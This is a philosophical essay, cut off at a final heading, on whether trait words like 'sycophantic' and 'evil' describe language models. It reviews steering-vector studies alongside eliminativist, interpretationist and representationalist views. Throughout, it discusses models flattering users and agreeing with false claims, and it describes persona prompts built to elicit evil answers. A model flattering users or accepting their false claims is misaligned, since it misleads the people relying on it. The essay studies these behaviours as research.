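Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of the failures in the model's activations. A steering vector is the average of many activation differences, so it can point away from some of them. Suppose one question gives the difference (3, 0) and another gives (−2, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the first difference but −0.32 with the second. Steering with the average would therefore move the second question's activation away from the trait-matching side.

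Braun measured this agreement on 36 datasets of the same kind, building each vector from 250 pairs of activations in Llama 2-7B-Chat and testing it on 500 other prompts. Where the individual differences agreed closely with their average, steering had larger effects and shifted the model's answers the wrong way on fewer questions. In the six datasets that steered worst, the differences were widely scattered, and some were at right angles to the average. For these behaviours the direction may be mostly an artefact of averaging. Braun also found that different prompt styles gave different directions that steered about equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that behaviour alone can't show what a vector represents.

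Robertson and colleagues studied why the individual differences vary in direction. In each of three models, they combined five pairs of instructions with 100 questions for each concept, which gave 500 differences at every layer. The question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the instructions for 16%, and effects specific to each combination of the two for the remaining 42%. They conclude that a concept takes different forms in different contexts, so no single vector can represent it fully. Sycophancy was among the concepts whose direction depended most consistently on the question, while hallucination was among the most stable.

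The 42% is a share of the variation around the average direction, so it doesn't mean that 42% of each direction is specific to its question. Because there were 100 questions but only five pairs of instructions, questions would account for about 20% of the variation even if the directions were random and unrelated. The observed share is still about twice that. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports a broader result that points the same way. In each of four models, no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation in how context shifts the model's representations of concepts.

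### What the correlate view leaves unexplained

Defenders of trait words can reply that human traits are uneven too. A man who flatters his boss may be blunt with his brother, and we still call him sycophantic. So it isn't surprising that a model's sycophancy looks different when the question is about politics than when it is about a business plan.

This reply explains the variation in Robertson and colleagues' results better than the reversals in Tan and colleagues' results. It would be strange if strengthening a man's wish to please made him disagree more with half of the people he met. But some of the reversals may come from the test itself. Tan and colleagues steered every dataset at the same layer within each model, and Robertson and colleagues argue that the best layer differs between concepts, so a fixed choice can make a workable direction look useless. When they searched for the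 best layer and dose on Gemma 3 27B, the lowest score for any of the 20 concepts was 74. However, the better steering works for every concept, including "maritime", the less we learn about the model from its success with "sycophantic".

A stronger reply is that "by-product" is the wrong word for something that changes behaviour so dependably. *PERSONA* reports that trait scores rose steadily as the dose increased. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also took directions from OLMo-3 during pretraining and used them to steer the finished assistant in ordinary chat, without Alex. This often worked, even though the earliest usable directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The finished assistant therefore seems to write its own answers partly with representations it first learned for predicting other people's words. Sofroniew and colleagues make the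 related point that emotion vectors matter because of how they shape the model's behaviour, not merely because they exist.

I think a defender of the correlate view should accept this and drop the claim that trait directions are mere by-products.

There is still a serious case that the direction represents a concept the model uses when it writes and is not evidence of the model's own tendencies. Steering can't settle this, because adding the concept would change the answers whether or not the claim is true.

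Two results remain hard to explain on that narrower claim. First, Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis, without steering, partly predicted its later harmful answers, and that limiting its movement along the axis reduced them. Knowledge of what words mean doesn't obviously account for this, although the axis is not a direction for any single trait word. Second, models differ in how many traits can be steered. Zeng and colleagues tested 19 general personality and style traits and could steer 16 of them in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. Both models have presumably learned what "assertive" and "charismatic" mean, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them after pretraining. If so, steering results tell us something about a model's own dispositions, and defenders of the correlate view have to explain how they could do so if the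 directions reflect only the meanings of words.

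## The case for revising or abandoning trait words

The Assistant Axis seems to be a real internal variable, but no ordinary trait word describes it. Revisionists would expect this, because people developed words like "sycophantic" and "honest" to talk about one another, and a network that learned to predict text may organise its activity quite differently.

Philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s about whether ordinary psychological words will survive a mature science of the brain. Much of that argument also applies to language models.

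### Eliminative materialism

The most radical answer is eliminative materialism. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argued that our common-sense understanding of the mind is a theory, and one so badly wrong that neuroscience will eventually displace it. His main targets were beliefs and desires. He mentioned character only in passing, as one of the things a better theory might explain.

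Suppose Anna takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. This explanation relies on a rough law that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Laws can be false, and Churchland thought there was considerable evidence against the common-sense ones. They explain little about sleep, memory, mental illness or how people learn, and they have hardly improved since Sophocles. We also apply them to fewer things than people once did, when they literally believed that the wind could be angry and a river generous. Churchland also saw little prospect of connecting beliefs and desires to neuroscience and biology.

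Churchland compared this theory with alchemy. Alchemists thought a spirit they called mercury made metals shine and melt. They had some control over their materials, but Churchland put this down mostly to practical lore that apprentices learned from their masters. A researcher who adds a vector and gets more sycophantic answers also has a method that works. But people can manipulate something successfully and still be mistaken about what it is, even if, as the confirming view holds following Hacking, their success is a sign that something is real.

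Churchland then imagined a late defender of alchemy who argues that to have the spirit of mercury is just to be disposed to shine, to melt when heated and so on, and that no discovery about atoms could refute this. Churchland objected that the same move would rescue any theory, however bad. Someone could defend trait directions this way too. If researchers define the sycophancy direction as whatever raises sycophancy scores, the label can't be wrong, but we no longer learn anything from it about how the model works.

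He also imagined how a better theory might describe beliefs. The real state of a brain might be a shape in four or five dimensions, and a sentence the person would assert might be its one-dimensional shadow. The shadow would carry enough information for conversation, but too little for stating the laws that govern the shape. Researchers likewise reduce thousands of numbers to one when they project an activation onto a sycophancy direction. That number may help them predict flattery even if the model has no variable that corresponds to sycophancy.

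According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Stephen Stich's 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* argued that common sense sorts beliefs by what they are about, and that this way of sorting is vague, ignores differences that matter to how the mind works, and breaks down for very young children and people with mental illness. Stich's later short article, also titled *Eliminative Materialism*, separates two conclusions that eliminativists draw. The weaker is that a finished science of the mind won't mention beliefs and desires, and the stronger is that they don't exist. The weaker doesn't imply the stronger, because plenty of things, such as clothes, exist even though no science has much use for the category.

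Stich also reports Martin Davies's argument that many neural networks don't fit the common-sense view of concepts, on which a single inner state is active whenever someone uses a given concept. These networks have no such state, because they represent coffee in a cup differently from coffee in a pot. Researchers who extract a sycophancy direction similarly expect one direction to be active whenever the model is being sycophantic. Robertson and colleagues found that the direction depends on the question, which looks rather like the coffee case.

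### Do the objections to eliminativism apply to trait words?

Tümkaya (2023), in *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*, reviews the usual objections and concludes that the theory survives most of them. Some of them don't apply to trait words. The best known is that eliminativists refute themselves, because nobody can assert that there are no beliefs without believing it. Churchland replied that this assumes the theory in dispute. He borrowed an example from Patricia Churchland, in which a 17th-century critic argues that anyone who denies the existence of vital spirit must lack it, and so must be dead. Even if that reply fails, the objection doesn't apply to trait words, because a person can deny that models are sycophantic without being sycophantic.

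Another objection is that common-sense psychology predicts people's actions well by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and the best explanation may be that it is roughly true. Eliminativists answer that the theories of phlogiston and vital spirit also looked successful until better theories replaced them. The argument from success is weaker for language models, because people have applied trait words to one another for thousands of years but to chatbots for only a few. The words' success with people is some reason to try them on models, but it isn't evidence that they work there.

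In *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) pointed out that a theory can leave a lot unexplained without being false. This seems right, and it applies to trait words too. "Sycophantic" can be true of a model even though it doesn't explain how the model does arithmetic.

The most troublesome objection is that ordinary psychological words imply very little about what goes on inside. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) defends a version of common-sense psychology that discoveries about how the mind processes information couldn't overturn. Likewise, if "sycophantic" describes only what a model tends to do, nothing in its activations could show that the word is empty or confirm it. Someone who defends trait words this way therefore has to give up the confirming view.

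Stich himself later abandoned eliminativism. He worried that nobody can say how badly a theory must misdescribe something before we should conclude that the thing doesn't exist. Egan (2009) thinks he was right to change his mind, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. One can reply that "demon" clearly refers to nothing, even if no philosopher has a good general account of why. But trait words are more like the borderline cases that worried Stich, because some answers really do flatter people, so "sycophantic" will always have something to apply to.

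This makes a milder position more plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it revisionary materialism, the view that common-sense psychology will turn out partly right, and that scientists will revise its categories and drop only some of them. The encyclopedia gives "weed" as an example of a category that is real but unscientific. Weeds exist, but the word groups plants by whether people want them, so botanists don't use it as a scientific category. "Evil" might be a word like this, because it groups actions by how strongly we condemn them. If so, researchers could find the causes of a model's harmful answers without finding one that corresponds to evil.

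Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, argues that breaking up a category is not eliminativism, since it doesn't deny that the members exist. The distinction matters for safety because a developer who learns that "sycophancy" covers three separate tendencies still has three problems to fix, which wouldn't be the case if there were no such thing as sycophancy.

### Five things that can happen to a word

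After comparing a word with the structure they found, scientists have variously kept the word, split it, merged it with another, redrawn its boundaries or dropped it.

Physicists kept the word "light" even though their theory of it changed greatly. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell calculated how fast electromagnetic waves should travel, and the figure matched the measured speed of light. In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz produced such waves and showed that they reflect and bend as light does. Physicists kept the word, rather than concluding that light didn't exist, because electromagnetic waves did nearly everything that people had attributed to light.

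Psychologists now divide "memory" into separate abilities. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of events. But when Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over several days, even though he didn't remember having done it before. On its own, this might show only that tracing is easier than remembering events. Researchers later found the opposite pattern in people with Parkinson's disease, who could remember a training session but had trouble learning the habit it taught. Together, the findings showed that either ability could fail without the other. Psychologists still use "memory" as a general term, but they don't expect one mechanism behind it.

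Some philosophers want to abandon certain terms altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Griffiths argued that psychologists should stop using the general term "emotion" because it covers quick automatic reactions such as fear, more thoughtful states such as jealousy, and states that depend on culture. Critics reply that the same reasoning would rule out "memory", which remains useful.

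Doctors merged consumption, a wasting disease of the lungs, with scrofula, which swells the glands of the neck. They did so because the two diseases share a cause, even though their symptoms are quite different. In 1882 Robert Koch reported the same bacterium in tissue from both, and he gave animals tuberculosis by injecting them with it.

The word "fish" once covered whales, which live in the sea and have fins, but naturalists narrowed its meaning. Whales breathe air, have warm blood and suckle their young, and Linnaeus classified them as mammals in 1758. You can infer far more about a whale's insides from knowing that it is a mammal than from knowing that it swims.

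Chemists dropped "phlogiston", a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. The theory implied that metals lose something when they turn to powder in a fire, but they gain weight. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier heated metals in sealed vessels and found that the total weight stayed the same until he let air in, so the metal had taken something from the air. Some defenders suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, but chemists gave up the theory because Lavoisier had a better explanation, in terms of oxygen. They kept one of its insights, that burning, rusting and breathing are processes of the same kind. Researchers could likewise drop a trait word and still keep part of the grouping it suggested.

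Trait words for language models might need to be split, merged or abandoned. Some experiments suggest that models represent different kinds of sycophancy separately, so we may need more than one word for it. We may also need to merge several words if one direction underlies many kinds of misconduct.

### Do human traits have a single cause?

The words in these cases were kept or abandoned depending on whether they matched something, such as a bacterium or a kind of wave. Trait words for people may not work this way.

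Psychologists often treat a construct such as extraversion as a latent variable, a hidden quantity on which all its signs depend. In the simplest model, each sign is

x = λθ + e,

where θ is the person's extraversion, λ is how strongly the sign depends on it, and e is everything else that affects the sign. On this model, going to parties, talking a lot and having many friends occur together because they share a cause. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that this model makes sense only if the latent variable really exists. They added that the usual evidence is about differences between people, so it doesn't show that the variable is a cause at work inside any one person.

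Borsboom and other colleagues later developed an alternative, the network view, in which the signs of a trait cause one another. A woman who likes people goes to parties, makes friends there, and hears about more parties from them. On this view, "extraversion" is a name for the cluster of signs, and no underlying trait causes them.

Correlations alone may not settle which view is right. Suppose three signs of extraversion correlate with one another at .64. A common cause that correlates with each sign at .8 would produce this, because .8 × .8 = .64, but so could a network in which each sign strengthens the other two equally. The two views differ on what happens when somebody changes one sign. Taking a shy man to parties might make him more talkative if extraversion is a network, but not if it is a common cause.

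A language model's sycophancy could be a network too, because the model reads its own answer as it writes it. Once it has opened with "What a thoughtful argument", agreement is probably a more natural way to continue than a list of mistakes. Researchers could test this by writing a flattering first sentence for the model, holding the activation's position along the sycophancy direction fixed, and checking whether the model then accepts more of the user's false claims. If it did, the signs of sycophancy would be supporting one another by a route that bypasses the direction.

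### Should models meet a stricter standard than people?

If extraversion is a network, we can correctly call people extraverted even though no single thing inside them is their extraversion. It would then be unfair to refuse to call a model sycophantic just because researchers can't find a single internal cause.

There are still reasons to ask for more evidence about models than about people. We know enough about people in general to say that a colleague who flattered everyone last year will probably do it again, but a model can play a flatterer in one conversation and a harsh critic in the next. Researchers can also intervene inside a model in ways that psychologists can't inside a person, so they have less excuse for leaving open whether trait words describe it.

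The evidence required should depend on the claim. Someone who says that a model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter users, needs the kind of evidence we would want about a colleague, drawn from a wide range of situations. Someone who labels a vector "sycophancy" is claiming that the model has an internal variable corresponding to the word, and should have to show that it does, as they would for a human brain.

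### Criteria for choosing an outcome

For claims about internal structure, the historical cases suggest the following tests.

| Outcome | What researchers would need to find |
|---|---|
| Keep | One internal variable changes nearly all the behaviours the word covers, and changes them more than it changes neighbouring behaviours |
| Split | Researchers can change one of the behaviours without the others, and the others without that one |
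| Merge | The directions for two words change the same behaviours to about the same degree, and whatever is distinctive about each direction has little effect |
| Redraw | One variable changes a stable group of behaviours, but the group leaves out some that the word covers or includes some that it doesn't |
| Drop | No variable, or small set of variables, explains the behaviours the word covers better than it explains an arbitrary selection, and some other vocabulary predicts them better |

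Suppose, using invented figures, that steering along one direction raises agreement with false claims by 30 points and excessive praise by 3, while steering along a second does the reverse. Results like these would justify splitting "sycophancy" into two. If the first direction raised both behaviours by 30 points and the second raised only praise, the case for a split would be weaker, because praise might simply be easier to raise than agreement.

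Researchers should decide how large a difference counts before they see the results, because almost any two behaviours will differ a little. Before they drop a word because a search found nothing, they should show that their method can find a variable that is there, for example by training a tendency into a model and checking that the method detects it.

Nobody has to decide in advance whether to keep, revise or abandon a trait word. *Method Before Ontology*, a reply to Ramsey, argues that conclusions about what exists should follow from successful scientific practice. Researchers can likewise use a label such as "sycophancy" as a working name for a trait direction while they test it. If the label fails the tests, they should rename the direction, but people can still call models that flatter them "sycophantic."

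## Views on which internal directions do not settle the matter

If people can still call a model sycophantic after researchers rename its sycophancy direction, then whether the word is true of the model doesn't depend on the direction. Some philosophers hold views that would explain why. They reject the assumption that a trait word fits a model only if something inside the model corresponds to it, which the confirming, correlate and revisionary views mostly rely on.

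### Traits as patterns in behaviour

The best-known version of interpretationism comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People predict one another quite well by assuming that others have beliefs and desires and act sensibly on them. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that this success must depend on some order in the world, since nobody can predict what is completely random. He called his position mild realism, because he thought beliefs are real in the way that patterns are real.

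Dennett compared beliefs with centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle, so nobody would find it by taking the ring apart. But it isn't just a convenient fiction, because an engineer who puts it in the wrong place will be wrong about when the ring tips over. According to Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, Dennett had once called his view "instrumentalism" but came to regard the label as a tactical error, since he had always been a sort of realist.

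*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) restates Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real, which is that there must be a description of the data that is more efficient than a complete listing. Suppose a researcher records, for 1,000 conversations, whether a model accepts a user's false claim. A complete listing takes 1,000 binary digits. If the model accepted the claim in 950 conversations, the researcher could instead write that it accepts such claims and list the 50 exceptions. Identifying one conversation in 1,000 takes ten digits, so the list takes about 500 digits, or half the space. The pattern passes the test even though the researcher has learned nothing about how the model works.

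But a model that can't tell true claims from false ones might also accept 950 of them, and that wouldn't make it sycophantic. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. A model is then sycophantic if, on the best account of its behaviour, it has something like a desire for approval and agrees with claims it doesn't believe. Researchers could look for this by checking whether the model rejects the same claims when no user has endorsed them.

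Interpretationists can also distinguish having a trait from playing a part. Keeling and Street imagine Roberta, who plays a Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. We can predict what Roberta will do during the game by attributing intolerance to the queen. We can predict it equally well by attributing to Roberta a wish to keep the game going and some ideas about the queen. This second description is better because it also predicts what she will do when another player stops to discuss the rules. By the same reasoning, a model that flatters people only when instructed to play a flatterer isn't sycophantic, because describing it as following instructions predicts its behaviour better.

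### Traits as dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein describe dispositionalism, a closely related view, as the view that someone believes a claim if he is disposed to behave as if it were true. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version that includes dispositions to think and feel as well as to act, and compares having a belief to having a personality trait. Chalmers (2025) reports in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Schwitzgebel also offers a modified notion, "belief*", that avoids questions about consciousness. People could modify "sycophancy" in the same way and use it for models without supposing that a model feels any wish for approval.

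A trait word already stands for a lasting tendency, so dispositionalism applies to it easily. A wine glass, a biscuit and a dead leaf are all fragile because they would break easily, although they have little in common inside. If sycophancy is like fragility, a model that reliably flatters people is sycophantic whether or not it has a sycophancy direction, and a model that has the direction but hardly ever flatters anyone isn't sycophantic.

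For a dispositionalist, finding the internal cause of a model's behavior can be evidence that a trait word describes the model, though it isn't what makes the word true. A disposition covers situations that nobody has tried. A glassmaker who finds tiny cracks in a pane can predict that it will break under a load it has never carried. Likewise, a researcher who knows what produces a model's flattery may be able to predict flattery in a new setting.

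One objection is that trait words would then explain nothing. A doctor in one of Molière's plays explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, and "it flattered you because it is sycophantic" may seem just as empty. But this explanation does rule out some others, since it implies that the model agreed for some reason other than the claim being true, and that the agreement wasn't a one-off.

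A more serious difficulty is that models may not have stable dispositions. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this is potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. They suggest in reply that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce different behaviour with different users. The second reply would make sycophancy one of a chatbot's more stable traits, but it needs independent support because almost any inconsistency could be explained as an attempt to please someone.

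### A behavioural test for beliefs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested part of this dispute experimentally. They inferred a single number from some of a model's answers about a case, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and asked whether it could predict the model's other answers about the same case.

Nine models answered 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases. The cases were split evenly among patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be werewolves in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and survey experiments in which one condition might have produced a higher average than the other. In three questions the models estimated how likely the uncertain fact was, and in the other 13 they made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

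Twelve of the decisions formed four groups of three, and each group put one choice in three ways. In one group, the first version told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. The second stated that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. Anyone who wants only the best average result should act at the same probability in all three.

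For each case, the researchers assumed a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and related it to each decision by

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α and β are numbers fitted to each question, with β positive. With invented values of α = 1.39 and β = 2, the model would act 20% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third, and 80% of the time when z is 0.5. A larger β makes the change more abrupt. After fitting the formula on some cases, the researchers took new cases, inferred z from the model's three probability answers, and predicted its 13 decisions. They also did the reverse.

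The predictions for highly capable models ranked cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Replacing z with two hidden numbers didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate for a way of presenting the choice, or a kind of case, that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. For the best models, the answer to one question asking for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

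This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to strong models helps to predict their decisions, at least when the decision depends on one yes-or-no fact. But every question about a patient included the same profile, so a system that recalculated the probability each time would also give consistent answers. An interpretationist would say that such a system has a belief. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything, and they don't try to settle whether beliefs require a particular kind of internal state.

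They didn't test traits, but they point out that sycophancy and deception are defined partly by what a model believes. Researchers could also adapt the method to a trait such as sycophancy. They could infer one number from how much a model praises weak essays and agrees with false claims, then test whether that number predicts how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. If two numbers predicted this much better than one, that would be a reason to replace "sycophancy" with two terms, and the test would not require looking inside the model. It would require many models, or many versions of one model, because a model's traits should vary much less than its beliefs about kidney disease, which change from patient to patient.

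### Views on which internal states do matter

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a mind must have internal states that stand for things and play the right part in producing behaviour. So two systems that behave alike could differ in what they believe or want. Goldstein and Levinstein review five conditions that philosophers have set for representation, and argue that language models meet all of them to some degree. These conditions could also be applied, at least roughly, to a sycophancy direction.

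| Condition on representation | What researchers would need to find |
|---|---|
| It carries information | An activation's position along the direction indicates how sycophantic the answer is |
| It has causal effects | Moving the activation along the direction changes the answer |
| It takes part in reasoning of a familiar kind | The effect depends sensibly on what the model takes the user to want |
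| Its structure mirrors what it represents | The direction is related to those for flattery and bluntness much as the traits are related |
| It arose by selection | Training favoured the state because it represented what it does |

Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the first two conditions with a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello only from lists of moves. A probe could read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. This is better evidence than there is for most trait directions, because an Othello board has an exact state to check the probe against.

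Probing and steering provide evidence mainly about the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet. Someone who wants to please an editor will criticise a manuscript harshly if he knows that she wants harsh criticism. So if adding the sycophancy direction makes a model praise an essay even when the user has asked only for its faults, the direction is probably increasing praise rather than anything like a wish to please. The origin of trait directions raises a problem for the fifth condition. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable trait directions very early in pretraining, so training may have favoured them for predicting other people's flattery, not for producing the model's own.

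Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have internal representations, but that the evidence is inconclusive on whether models have stable dispositions to act. They expect representationalists to find it easier to settle whether models have minds, because researchers can examine everything inside a model.

Chalmers argues that finding the right concept inside a model would not be enough. Even if a model's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, it could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Once we know the whole proposition, we still need to know the model's attitude to it, since believing that a war has started is very different from having war as a goal. Chalmers calls the search for such attitudes "propositional interpretability". One of its long-term aims is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's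 most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes.

A log of a model's beliefs and aims might record that the model believed an essay was weak, aimed to please its author, and therefore called the essay strong. This would support the word "sycophantic" far better than activity along one direction, because that direction could be equally active when the model warns someone about flattery.

Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. A trait is a standing tendency, so on this view activity along the sycophancy direction would belong to a single episode, and the trait would lie in whatever makes such episodes frequent. To find the trait, researchers would have to study when the direction becomes active in ordinary use, as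 well as what happens when they strengthen it.

Chalmers contrasts two versions of a project from the 1970s, in which the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis each wanted to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Davidson let the interpreter use only facts about behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts. A sycophancy direction is therefore inadmissible as evidence on Davidson's version, but on Lewis's it is one fact among many, and the interpreter still has to show that the best overall account of the model includes sycophancy.

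### Whose trait is it?

Interpretationists also have to say which thing the pattern belongs to. "The model" can mean a set of weights, which millions of people may use at once, or an instance, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation. Smolin and Wilder compared the two for Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each domain, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning without settling on a number. The researchers then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An instance's own answers generally predicted its decisions better than a different instance's answers did, though those usually helped too.

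Beliefs seem to belong partly to the model and partly to the instance, and the same may be true of traits. Researchers usually build a sycophancy direction by averaging over many conversations, so the direction alone can't show what is happening in any one of them.

Keeling and Street propose a third candidate, the character that a user talks to. They argue that a character is a pattern in the conversation, because successive replies may come from several copies of a model, or from different models. They allow that a model may encode characters as directions, but regard these as only potential minds until a conversation brings them out. If they are right, a sycophancy direction would show that a model can produce a sycophantic character, but that character would exist only in a conversation. They assume that interpretationism is plausible and don't try to prove it true.

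*Fictionalism about Personas*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that personas are fictional characters that a model generates, and that interpretability researchers should distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters. We call Hamlet indecisive without concluding anything about Shakespeare. On this view, a direction that makes Llama write like a violent extremist is evidence about the extremist in the text, and perhaps about how Llama produces him.

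The distinction between a model and the character it plays matters less for a chatbot's usual character, because developers train the model to produce that character in nearly every conversation. People who call the chatbot sycophantic could mean that its usual character is, and their complaint would be just as justified. The distinction matters more when researchers extract a direction by telling a model to play a flatterer, because the trait then belongs first to a character they asked for.

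### Can a single direction have a meaning?

Holists about meaning raise a different doubt. They hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, so nobody could understand "sycophantic" without understanding words such as "praise" and "sincere". Grindrod (2026) defends a view of this kind about how language models capture word meanings in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. The paper also considers the rival idea that a word's meaning in a model is a sum of separate features, each with its own meaning.

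One argument for the rival idea is that sparse autoencoders can rebuild an activation by adding features together, so the features must be its parts. In reply, Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Some columns will be interchangeable, and combining them will reproduce many words, but no column will be part of any word's meaning. Likewise, rebuilding an activation from features doesn't show that the features are units of meaning. Grindrod grants that autoencoder features often make sense to human readers, which counts in favour of the rival idea.

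He also examines the features active in a small model when it reads a phrase from *Moby Dick* about growing grim. Four features account for nearly all the activity on the word "growing". The strongest responds to forms of the verb "grow", so the breakdown does little to explain the word in simpler terms. Others respond to things like the "-ing" ending.

Grindrod's argument is about the meaning of words and doesn't rule out a single direction that controls sycophancy. But it does make it risky to label a direction by looking at it alone, and comparing it with many others would be better. Holists who work with word vectors treat two models as capturing a word more similarly the more nearest neighbours it shares across them. Researchers could likewise check whether the sycophancy directions in two models have the same neighbours among directions for other traits.

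### Two models that behave alike

Suppose that models A and B have flattered users equally often in every test anyone has run. In A, a single direction controls flattery of every kind, and removing it stops the flattery. B has no such direction and flatters because of thousands of narrow rules, some for poems and others for business plans. A model like B is plausible, since Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that the Othello model chooses its moves partly through a large collection of narrow rules.

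On the confirming view, only model A's internal structure supports calling it "sycophantic". An interpretationist would call both models sycophantic, because the word predicts their behaviour equally well. A dispositionalist would too, if the models would also behave alike in untested situations.

Representationalists would need to know more about both A and B, because a single direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for the right kind of internal state. B might represent the user's approval as a goal in a more complicated form than a single direction, and follow its narrow rules to win that approval. A's direction might produce praise whether or not the user wants it, in which case A would fail the test that the man with the editor passes.

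The interpretationist's verdict is closest to how people use trait words, which they apply to one another without requiring a single inner cause. But the internal difference between A and B could matter when a developer tries to change them. Suppose the developer trains both to stop praising bad poems. If the training weakens A's one direction, A should also become less flattering about business plans. B may keep praising business plans as before, because the training changed only its rules about poems.

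Two models that behaved alike before the training would then behave differently after it. A dispositionalist who counts a model's response to training among its dispositions would have to say that A and B already differed before the training, and would have a reason to look for the direction. A developer who hasn't looked for it would need to test each model on business plans separately before concluding that the training had removed the flattery.

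## Whether the label is an assumption or a finding

A developer has to start with the word "flattery" to find a flattery direction in model A. Critics call this circular, because researchers get back the trait word they put in. That is partly true, but the charge combines several complaints, including that the name is only a definition, that researchers test the vector with the same criterion they used to build it, and that a trait word implies far more than anybody has tested.

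### Where the trait word enters

The study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the word "evil" at nearly every stage. It began with five pairs of character descriptions. In one pair, the evil Alex treats every action as a chess move toward other people's suffering and speaks with quiet malice, while the good Alex has a strong ethical compass and promotes human wellbeing. The first description reads like a thriller and the second like a reference letter, so they differ in style as well as in morals.

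The researchers then followed the usual method, ending with a judge model that scored the steered text for evil. Many studies also filter the examples before subtracting. *Persona Matters* (2026) kept an answer only if GPT-4.1-mini gave it at least 50 out of 100 for showing the trait and at least 50 for coherence.

| Stage | How researchers use the word "evil" | Can the stage fail? |
|---|---|---|
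| Writing the prompts | They describe evil and good behaviour | Hardly ever, since a language model can do this for almost any word |
| Producing the examples | They tell the model to act on the descriptions | Yes: gpt-oss-20b refused |
| Filtering the examples | A judge keeps the answers it considers evil | Rarely: almost all of Lu and colleagues' 240 traits passed their filter |
| Subtracting the averages | They call the result the evil direction | No |
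| Steering and scoring | A judge scores the new text for evil | Yes: some traits barely move |

The subtraction always produces a vector, because any two sets of answers differ. If researchers sorted answers by tossing a coin and called one pile "evil", they would still get an "evil" vector. Adding that vector probably wouldn't raise evil scores, though, so researchers do learn something from the last stage. They learn that one vector can bring back much of the behaviour without the instruction, but whether that behaviour is evil depends on the judge.

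### The name as a definition

An operational definition identifies a property with the procedure for measuring it. Under such a definition, "the evil direction" is short for "whatever direction the procedure produces from this description of evil", so nobody could discover that the name was wrong. This is harmless as an abbreviation, but most people who use such names mean more by them.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study reporting that GPT models, like people, preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals. When other researchers changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. A strict operationalist can't object to this, because the two versions are different procedures and so measure different properties. Anyone else will say that at least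 one version failed to measure moral preferences, which implies that a moral preference is more than the answers to a particular questionnaire.

A developer who builds a sycophancy direction from 20 questions and then uses it to monitor real conversations is assuming that sycophancy also occurs outside those questions. This assumption makes the name more than a definition, but it also means the name could be wrong.

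Lin describes a stricter standard from Borsboom and his colleagues, under which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Steering appears to meet the second condition, but the score would also go up if steering had increased gloom instead and the judge counted gloom as evil.

### Testing a vector with the criterion that built it

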